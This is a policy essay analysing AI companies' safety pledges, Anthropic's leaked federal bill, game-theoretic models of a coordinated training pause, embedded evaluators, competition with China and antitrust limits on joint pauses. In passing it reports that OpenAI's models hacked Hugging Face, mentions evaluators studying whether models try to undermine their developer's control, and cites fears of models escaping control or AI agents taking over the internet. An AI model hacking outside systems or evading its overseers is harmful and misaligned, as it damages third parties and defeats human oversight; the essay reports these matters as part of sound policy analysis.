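Some critics think AI companies welcome regulation. In October 2025 Sacks, then still in the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had supported SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration on many things.

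A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a law requires every AI company to spend $20 million a year on testing and audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. If the start-up closes and its customers bring the large company an extra $50 million of profit, the large company is $30 million better off under the law.

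*For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, presents a formal model of when companies seek stricter standards for their own products. It also shows that companies can get those standards by choosing which scientific information to give regulators. AI companies are well placed to do this because they hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models.

The charge that AI developers back regulation to hold back start-ups is weaker when a law covers only frontier developers, because most start-ups don't train frontier models. Such a law could still favour a developer that has already paid for evaluators and security over one that has not. But if the evaluators and security are worth having, the public benefits from the law whatever its backers' motives.

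Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Fortune (2026) countered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That addresses the claim that regulation would ruin the AI industry, but not Sacks's accusation, because an industry can thrive while its smaller companies disappear.

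In September, Sacks made his advice to slow down without the government's permission a test of OpenAI's and Anthropic's motives. If they didn't do it, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Slowing down alone would be evidence of sincerity because it would put a company at a disadvantage. But refusing wouldn't show that a company was insincere, since one that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might also refuse to go first, for the reasons Anthropic gave in February.

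Anthropic went first when it delayed its next model in November. Anyone who accepted Sacks's test should give it some credit for this, although a six-week delay might also be worthwhile for the company if it led to a law that protected it for years.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for a different reason. According to UA.News, he thinks capture normally happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Capture can also weaken rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies influence regulation and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake, all of which are arguments against a slowdown.

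### Why a company might want to be bound

A company could also ask for a law because it wants to be more careful but can't rely on others to do the same. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a specific use, such as medical screening. Each can add safety, and they share the revenue. In this model, a weak law can make AI less safe.

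In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no law, each adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety would cost a company more than its share of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.5, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

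Now suppose a law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to make sure that the final product's safety reaches 0.4. The product was already safer than that, but the developer can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and its profit rises to 0.2. The specialist has to add all 0.4 and keeps only 0.04, which is still better than giving up. The law has reduced safety from 0.5 to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, for any revenue split in which neither company takes everything, some weak rule will reduce safety in this way.

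A stronger law that binds both companies has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must bring the final product to 1. Each then adds 0.5 to safety, receives 0.5 and pays 0.25, which leaves it with 0.25. Compared with having no law, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more.

The two companies could not get this result with a promise, because once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25. That would raise the specialist's profit to 0.3125 and cut the developer's to 0.125. The developer expects this, so it never invests. Both companies would therefore be willing to pay for a law that forced them to keep their agreement.

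The two companies in the model are a supplier and a customer, and both earn more when the product is safer. Rival frontier developers are in a harder position, because one of them may win customers by being less careful. But a reciprocal pledge among rivals has the same weakness as the promise between the developer and the specialist: each company does best by breaking it while the others keep it. A developer could therefore want a law without being unusually public-spirited or wanting to put another company out of business. The law would have to be hard for the other developers to evade.

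### Anthropic's leaked bill

A company's draft bill is better evidence of what it wants than its speeches are. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes a company spokesperson as saying the bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

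The government could block a model only in narrow circumstances. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that there would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

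The court would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

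Hashim judged Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and developers could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought courts would find it harder to stop a dangerous model under the draft than under existing law.

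This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote in June, that Congress should override state laws only with a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. Alex Bores, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considered the bill weaker than the June proposal and in places weaker than state laws already in force.

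The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. It had good provisions on security, and it gave evaluators a continuing role and better access to information. It also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress would not pass a law unless it limited regulation, and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law. Mowshowitz observed that the Hugging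 Face hack would not have met those thresholds.

Anthropic had reason to fear abuse. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company with that experience might well want a judge to stand between it and the Commerce Department, even if it sincerely wanted regulation. This explains the difficult procedure for blocking a model, but not why evaluators should be able to certify themselves, since an unlicensed evaluator doesn't protect a company from a hostile president.

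The draft most resembles the behaviour in Maxwell and colleagues' model, with a modest law in place of modest voluntary restraint. A weak federal law that overrides state laws could satisfy enough people to prevent a stronger one. The draft does not fit the theory of raising rivals' costs very well, because cheap and undemanding audits would be unlikely to drive anyone out of business. It would also be a poor choice for a company that hopes to bind its competitors, because a careless competitor could hire a lenient evaluator.

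The bill was only a discussion draft, though, and companies often start with what they think can pass. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly called for licensed testers, thresholds set by an agency, and federal rules that states could exceed in most areas. Critics had objected to the draft on all these points. Either Anthropic had planned to ask for more all along, or the criticism changed its position. A new version of the bill would be better evidence than the essay, since the draft shows how much Anthropic's published principles can differ from the text it gives legislators. Tabarrok's argument is relevant here too. The debate about AI may be public, but Anthropic circulated this bill privately, and critics could respond only because someone leaked it.

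### What tips the balance

A pledge is most likely to lead to a law when some important companies refuse to join. Companies that joined then bear costs that their competitors avoid, so they have a reason to want it enforced, and the public can see that voluntary restraint has not solved the problem. It also helps if the pledge is precise enough for a legislator to copy. Anthropic's 2023 policy met the first condition only briefly, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had similar policies, and its most important thresholds were too vague to put into a statute.

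Voluntary restraint is most likely to replace a law when nearly every company joins, the terms are modest, and nobody checks whether the companies comply. Officials who would rather not legislate can then cite the arrangement as a reason not to. The White House Accord nearly fits this description, although it provides for outside auditors. A reciprocal pledge could have the same problem if companies weakened its requirements to make it easier to accept. If every developer stopped training, the public would get much more than a modest programme, but it would still have no protection once one of them started again.

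The strength of the threat of legislation matters as much as the terms. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a campaign for an AI law should then cost less and be more likely to succeed. If Maxwell and colleagues' model describes the industry well, the companies should then offer more restraint than they did in September. But if the companies conclude that they can no longer prevent a law, they have less reason to offer restraint and more reason to try to influence the law's wording.

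## How one company's pledge changes what its rivals do

A pledge to pause could slow AI development without any law if it led rivals to slow down too. Whether they would depends largely on what a company gains by continuing while another stops. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the petition for pacing, which acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from stepping back alone.

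### When each company would rather race

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to race or pause. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to them, counting both profit and safety, with A's payoff first.

| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A pauses** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if they both paused. If A pauses alone, this doesn't solve the problem, because B then gets 4 by racing instead of 3 by pausing.

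Now suppose A pledges to pause if B does and to race otherwise. If the pledge is binding and each company can see what the other is doing, B can no longer race alone. It has to choose between a joint pause, worth 3, and a joint race, worth 1, so it pauses. A has changed B's decision without giving up anything in advance, since A would have kept racing if B had refused.

If A can break its pledge without penalty, the pledge no longer works. Once B has paused, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its word. B can foresee this, so it expects to get 0 by pausing and keeps racing. But B doesn't have to be certain that A will keep its word. If B thinks the probability is *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to B and racing is worth 1, so B should pause if *q* is more than a third. A legal penalty or a large enough loss of reputation could give B that much confidence.

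A also has to be able to tell whether B has really stopped. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and the pause is meant to last a year. B would get 36 by pausing honestly. If B secretly continues and A finds out after *k* months, B gets 4 a month until then and 1 a month while both race, or 12 + 3*k* in total. B therefore gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than eight months. But a short lead in AI might be worth far more than 4 a month, and inspectors would then have to catch cheating sooner. If racing in secret were worth 10 a month, for example, B would come out ahead after three months.

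### When each company would rather pause together

A chief executive who fears the technology itself might not want to race ahead even if every rival stopped. Amodei, for example, worried in his September essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

If racing alone is worth only 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does better by pausing when B pauses, since 3 is more than 2, but still does better by racing when B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both companies want the joint pause but neither wants to pause alone.

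An unenforceable pledge can work here, because neither company gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should pause if *p* is more than a half. A pledge by B that raised A's estimate from 40% to 60% would change A's decision from racing to pausing.

B might still make the pledge insincerely. Even if B plans to race, it would rather have A pause, because racing alone is worth 2 to B and racing together is worth 1. A therefore has reason to want more than a pledge from B, such as access for inspectors.

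A reciprocal pledge will not persuade a company that prefers a joint race to a joint pause to stop. A company that is behind might have this preference, because a joint pause would keep it behind. For example, if company B values a joint pause at 0.5 and a joint race at 1, company A's promise to stop if B stops gives B no reason to do so.

It is hard to tell from public statements which of these situations the AI companies are in. Sam Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. That would be true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, since in each a joint pause is better for everyone than a joint race. The games differ in what a company would do if its rivals stopped and it could get away with continuing, and no developer has yet been in that position.

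### Six companies and a threshold

A pledge that takes effect only if every developer joins becomes less likely to take effect as the number of developers grows. If each of six companies joins independently with probability 0.8, the chance that all six join is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A pledge that required at least five to join would take effect about 66% of the time, and one that required at least four about 90%.

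Companies watch one another, so their decisions are not fully independent. If each of the six had an 80% chance of agreeing to pause, and all six always made the same choice, the unanimous condition would be met 80% of the time. The more closely companies follow each other, the less a unanimous condition reduces the chance of a pause.

A partial threshold also gives companies a reason not to join. If all six companies must join, one refusal means nobody pauses, so no company can keep developing while the others pause. If only five are needed, a company that expects the others to join can stay out and keep developing while they pause. If two companies try this, only four join and the pause fails. Each company's probability of joining may therefore be lower with a lower threshold, and the 66% estimate is probably too optimistic.

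If a company stays out of a pause, the others can stop only until it catches up. If the leading company is six months ahead of the nearest holdout and both normally advance at the same speed, the leader could stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before losing its lead. Which companies stay out may therefore matter more than how many do. Four companies could pause more safely with two holdouts a year behind them than five could with one holdout a month behind. A pledge could account for this by requiring every developer within, say, six months of the frontier to join, though someone would have to measure how far behind each developer is.

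Leads among American companies are small. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could use up half of its lead. But according to UA.News, smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. Holding back Mythos from February to June may have used up more of the lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Repeated delays of that length would erase such a lead unless rivals also slowed down.

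*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), proposes a much less demanding first step. A company would publish who has the power to stop its work, who checks their decisions, and how long its systems take to build compared with how long they take to check. It would not have to slow down or reveal anything about its models' abilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, such as the referee and the second signature, and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for the others. This is encouraging, but a list of safeguards that became established leaves out first steps that nobody followed. Publishing such details about a company would also do little by itself to change what a rival gains from racing, though it would make a later pledge easier to check.

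### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that it can improve its rivals' behaviour by competing with them in a race to the top. Amodei writes in his November essay that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic has published.

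In the prisoner's dilemma above, this would act as a bonus for pausing. Pausing lowers a company's payoff by 1, whether its rival races or pauses. If recruits and customers reward it with more than 1, it does better by pausing in either case. A practice that lowers the payoff by only 0.1 needs a much smaller reward. The race to the top should therefore spread practices that sacrifice little, such as publishing a safety policy, more easily than it spreads pauses.

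Amodei's evidence for the effect is his own experience of recruitment, and he does not name the practices that rivals copied. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Other companies could then misjudge how much the practice matters to recruits.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic has to race to build more powerful AI in order to lead the race to the top, and this makes its rivals race harder too. Amodei concedes that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so rivals who copied them would not become safe enough to make up for the extra speed. If the standards were high enough, the tradeoff might be worthwhile.

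Both men accept that a company can still influence others from second place, though Amodei thinks it has less influence there. A company that lost the lead by delaying its models would therefore keep some influence over safety. It might even gain influence if recruits and customers admired it for the delay.

### What rivals did after September

According to Berkowitz, Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay within an hour, Altman an hour and a half later, and Hassabis that evening. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had deliberately stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But he gave up nothing by endorsing the essay, and only Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

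OpenAI had its own reasons to act, since its models had hacked Hugging Face in July and Altman said that the company had helped to word the employees' petition. But he promised the same "employee-like access" as Amodei on the same day, which is good evidence that he was following Anthropic on that point. The promise was also fairly easy to make compared with a pause, so it is the kind of copying that the race to the top should produce.

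Anthropic kept its own promise unevenly. It first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

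The non-profit evaluator METR got much closer to what Amodei had described. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

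METR's first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason from a company that wants AI to develop more slowly, but the redactions mean that rivals have to trust METR's judgement because they can't examine the evidence themselves.

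On 16 November, OpenAI announced its programme with four outside organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

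This access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

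Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord and left out Altman's promise. The accord requires only an outside assessment of a company's controls, so OpenAI may have been judging itself by the easier of its two commitments. The accord also makes it harder to attribute the programme to Anthropic's example, because by November OpenAI had promised the president some form of outside evaluation.

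A reciprocal pledge requires confirmation that a company has stopped training, which none of OpenAI's four pilots would provide. They examine only the models, tests and training runs that the company chooses, so it could hide a run by leaving it out. METR's wider access at Anthropic is more promising, but rivals would need something similar at every company in the agreement.

A legal document may currently be better evidence of a pause than an inspector's report. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training it delayed, or will see when it begins. But Anthropic's 26 October filing for its share sale had already disclosed that it had chosen to delay training a new model by more than a month. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, which persuaded even this critic that the company had really postponed something.

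Any rival that read the filing closely also had five weeks' notice before Amodei's November essay. OpenAI responded within hours with its proposal to limit superintelligence, but did not announce a matching delay. Five days later it was too early to say that no rival would follow, especially since a company can postpone a training run without telling anyone.

Google did not visibly slow down. It unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 18 days after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's direction. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google first gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. This release was cautious, but Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November.

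These releases don't show that Google sped up to take advantage of Anthropic's caution, because the company had been working on Gemini 4 before the September essay. It also had strong reasons to continue. Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reports that Google had promised a new model for June and then abandoned it, and that a training run for such a model can cost up to $400 million. Some employees thought Gemini 4 would still trail Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in places, while others thought it had caught up. A company in this position might see a pause as prolonging its disadvantage.

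Anthropic also kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models in November, shortly before its shares began trading. These releases would have given rivals little reason to think Anthropic had stopped competing.

### Joining is easier than complying

Anthropic published the first safety policy in 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. Anthropic's example probably helped, but governments also pressed for such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and most of the twelve policies came after that.

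The companies copied the idea of having a safety policy more than they copied the strongest parts of each other's policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

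The best policies scored only 50% for their commitments to halt development. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies also judged the risk from their own models relative to the risk from their competitors' models. If one company weakened its safeguards, the others could then weaken theirs without breaking their own policies, so a company's example can also lower its rivals' standards.

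A written policy does not prove that a company follows it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

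Companies scored worst on protecting their models from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of the 11 hardly developed models of their own, so the commitment did not fit them well. Others may have had good security that they kept secret, since Wang and colleagues gave credit only for public evidence. But rivals could not see secret security either, and a company deciding whether to keep an expensive promise needs to know whether the others are keeping theirs.

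Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. Later signatories may have joined mainly to share the group's good reputation, or they may have scored lower because they had less time to act. Apple, for example, signed only five months before the study's cut-off date.

The chemical industry offers a longer record of this problem. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies later set up a programme called Responsible Care to improve their safety and their reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved on pollution more slowly than other chemical companies, and concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

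The reason is free riding. The public judged the industry as a whole, so a member could benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expensive improvements to others. If one member spent $10 million on cleaner plants and this created $20 million of goodwill shared equally among 20 companies, that member would get back only $1 million. Leading AI developers are fewer and much better known, so each should keep more of the credit for its restraint. But they also have much more to gain by cheating, if a few months' lead is as valuable as they seem to think.

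### Competition with China

The most common objection to a slowdown is that Chinese developers would not join it. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, because its openly available models have been catching up. If a pledge by six companies also required a Chinese developer to stop, and that developer had a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance of a pause would fall from 26% to about 5%.

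In September Amodei treated the lead over China as a limit on how much democracies could slow down. If they slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. In November he estimated that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by the whole American industry would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

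Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier itself. A developer that catches up by learning from its rivals' models and research may slow down when they offer less to learn from. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, and the lead would last longer than if China kept its pace. This is plausible for a laboratory that mostly copies, but less so for one that already does original research.

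Amodei also wants to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and supports three bills in Congress for that purpose. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and halves its speed. China would catch up in 18 months at full speed, or in 36 months if export controls reduced it to three-quarters of its normal speed. Effective controls could therefore give American companies a lot more time. They could also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, since the Chinese press already portrays American calls for restraint as an attempt to hold China back.

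Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety for it. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a short lead leaves less time for a slowdown that China does not join, so this evidence supports regulation better than it supports a long unilateral pause. A gap in test scores is also hard to convert into months of development.

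If the lead is too short to give companies the time they need, they would have to rely on a reciprocal agreement with China that China could verify. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, despite decades of hostility. Training runs are easier to hide than missiles, but the largest ones need huge amounts of chips and electricity, which inspectors could look for. A company can offer to admit inspectors, but it can't get them into Chinese data centres without the agreement of both governments.

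## What competition law lets AI companies agree

A reciprocal pledge succeeds only if rival companies pause together, and agreeing to do so may be illegal in the United States. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to prevent rivals from agreeing to compete less. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

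### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

When all the sellers in a market agree to produce less, the price rises and customers have nowhere else to go. Similarly, if the leading AI developers agree to stop training, their customers keep paying for the existing models because nobody offers a better one, and each developer saves the cost of its next training run. A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to its rivals, but a joint pause removes most of that risk. It could therefore be profitable even for companies that don't care about safety.

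Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se (in themselves), whatever the companies' reasons for making them. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to restrict output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

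The companies could also lose under the rule of reason, because a court may refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would be making a very similar argument if they claimed that racing makes their models dangerous.

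Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, because the danger is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no dealings with the companies. Felstead adds that courts sometimes decline to condemn an agreement automatically when they have little experience with its type. The companies would still have to explain why the engineers' case did not apply to them.

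The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private customers can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's essay called for slower development, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported a suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. None of the four had promised to stop anything on 12 September, so the public statements alone would be weak evidence of an agreement, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to argue that.

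### Four ways to arrange a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that combines a danger-triggered pledge with a reciprocal one. Frontier models are tested for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes once the developers understand the dangerous ability and have adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes the developers stop.

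In the loosest version, companies pause only because of public pressure. They publish their test results, outsiders raise the alarm about bad results, and each company decides for itself whether to pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this, because the companies haven't agreed to anything. Alaga and Schuett like this version least. It is the easiest to arrange, but nobody can make a company pause, and one developer that carries on might be enough to cause severe harm.

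The developers could instead sign a contract in which each promises to have its models tested by an outsider, to tell the others about any failure, and to pause whenever anyone's model fails, with a financial penalty for breaking the promise. This would give rivals much more reason to trust each other, but it carries the greatest legal risk, because a court might treat it as a plain agreement to restrict output and condemn it per se. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

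Using a shared auditor might reduce the risk. Each developer would sign a separate contract with the auditor, which would test everyone's models and tell all the developers to pause if any model failed. Alaga and Schuett find this version particularly promising as a compromise between what is good for society and what companies might accept. They expect separate agreements with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem, but note that they are not experts in antitrust law. Felstead, who specialises in it, is less confident. One company's failed test would still halt another's work, so the separate contracts could together function as an agreement between rivals. The companies would have a better argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left it no discretion.

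The evaluator METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, making it the closest thing to a shared auditor. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of the September proposals by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that a company can host embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. The legal position would change if both companies promised to pause whenever METR found a dangerous ability at either one.

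The last version is a law that requires developers to run the tests and pause when a model fails. A company that pauses to comply with this law has not conspired with anyone, so it does not violate antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually face such a law, but they warn that it would take time to pass and companies might lobby to weaken it.

They also acknowledge that companies could abuse a pausing scheme. A leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back rivals, and a lagging developer might do so to catch up. An antitrust regulator would have good reason to worry about both.

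### "We will stop if you stop"

Birch, one of the invented companies introduced earlier, promises to stop training if every other frontier developer verifiably stops. It has no agreement with anyone, so the announcement alone should not violate Section 1. But the announcement looks a lot like an offer, since it specifies what rivals must do and what Birch will do in return. If they stop, a plaintiff could argue that they accepted the offer.

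In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is ahead and to start assisting it, which raises a similar question. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing is probably lawful by itself because it is one-sided. But assisting would require the other company's consent, and OpenAI says it would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", which might be illegal restrictions of output. The word "verifiably" in Birch's pledge is difficult because companies can each stop training without speaking to one another, but they can hardly inspect each other's data centres without agreeing how.

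Birch's best defence is that companies may watch their rivals and respond to them. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that similar behaviour by competitors does not violate Section 1 unless they have agreed on it. Birch could add that it made its pledge publicly, partly to persuade legislators, and gave reasons unrelated to raising prices.

Birch has said publicly that it will not stop alone. If it stops soon after its rivals do, that statement would suggest that it was relying on them, and a plaintiff could offer it as evidence of an understanding. A company that had pledged to stop if its tests showed danger could cite the test results as its reason for stopping.

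The FTC may not have to wait for rivals to respond. The law that created it bans "unfair methods of competition", and the commission has used that ban against companies that invited a rival to collude. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers. On a conference call with analysts, the company's chief executive had described the terms on which it would end a price war with its only competitor. Valassis settled. Birch's pledge is also a public statement of terms. Unlike Valassis, Birch gives a safety reason for its offer, but after the engineers' case it is uncertain how much that would help.

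Alaga and Schuett advise developers to make their commitments independently, without discussing them with each other. When a developer warns others about a dangerous ability, they say, it should not mention any plan to pause or encourage them to pause. This is sensible legal advice, but it is hard to follow if a company's pledge is meant to get its rivals to pause.

Holland & Knight similarly say that a court would view an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second agreement is legally safer, but it does not include a slowdown. Anthropic's statement in June that it "expected" to pause if others verifiably did is also legally safer than a firm offer, but it gives rivals less to rely on. Antitrust law may be one reason companies word their pledges so loosely, though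 loose wording suits them in other ways too.

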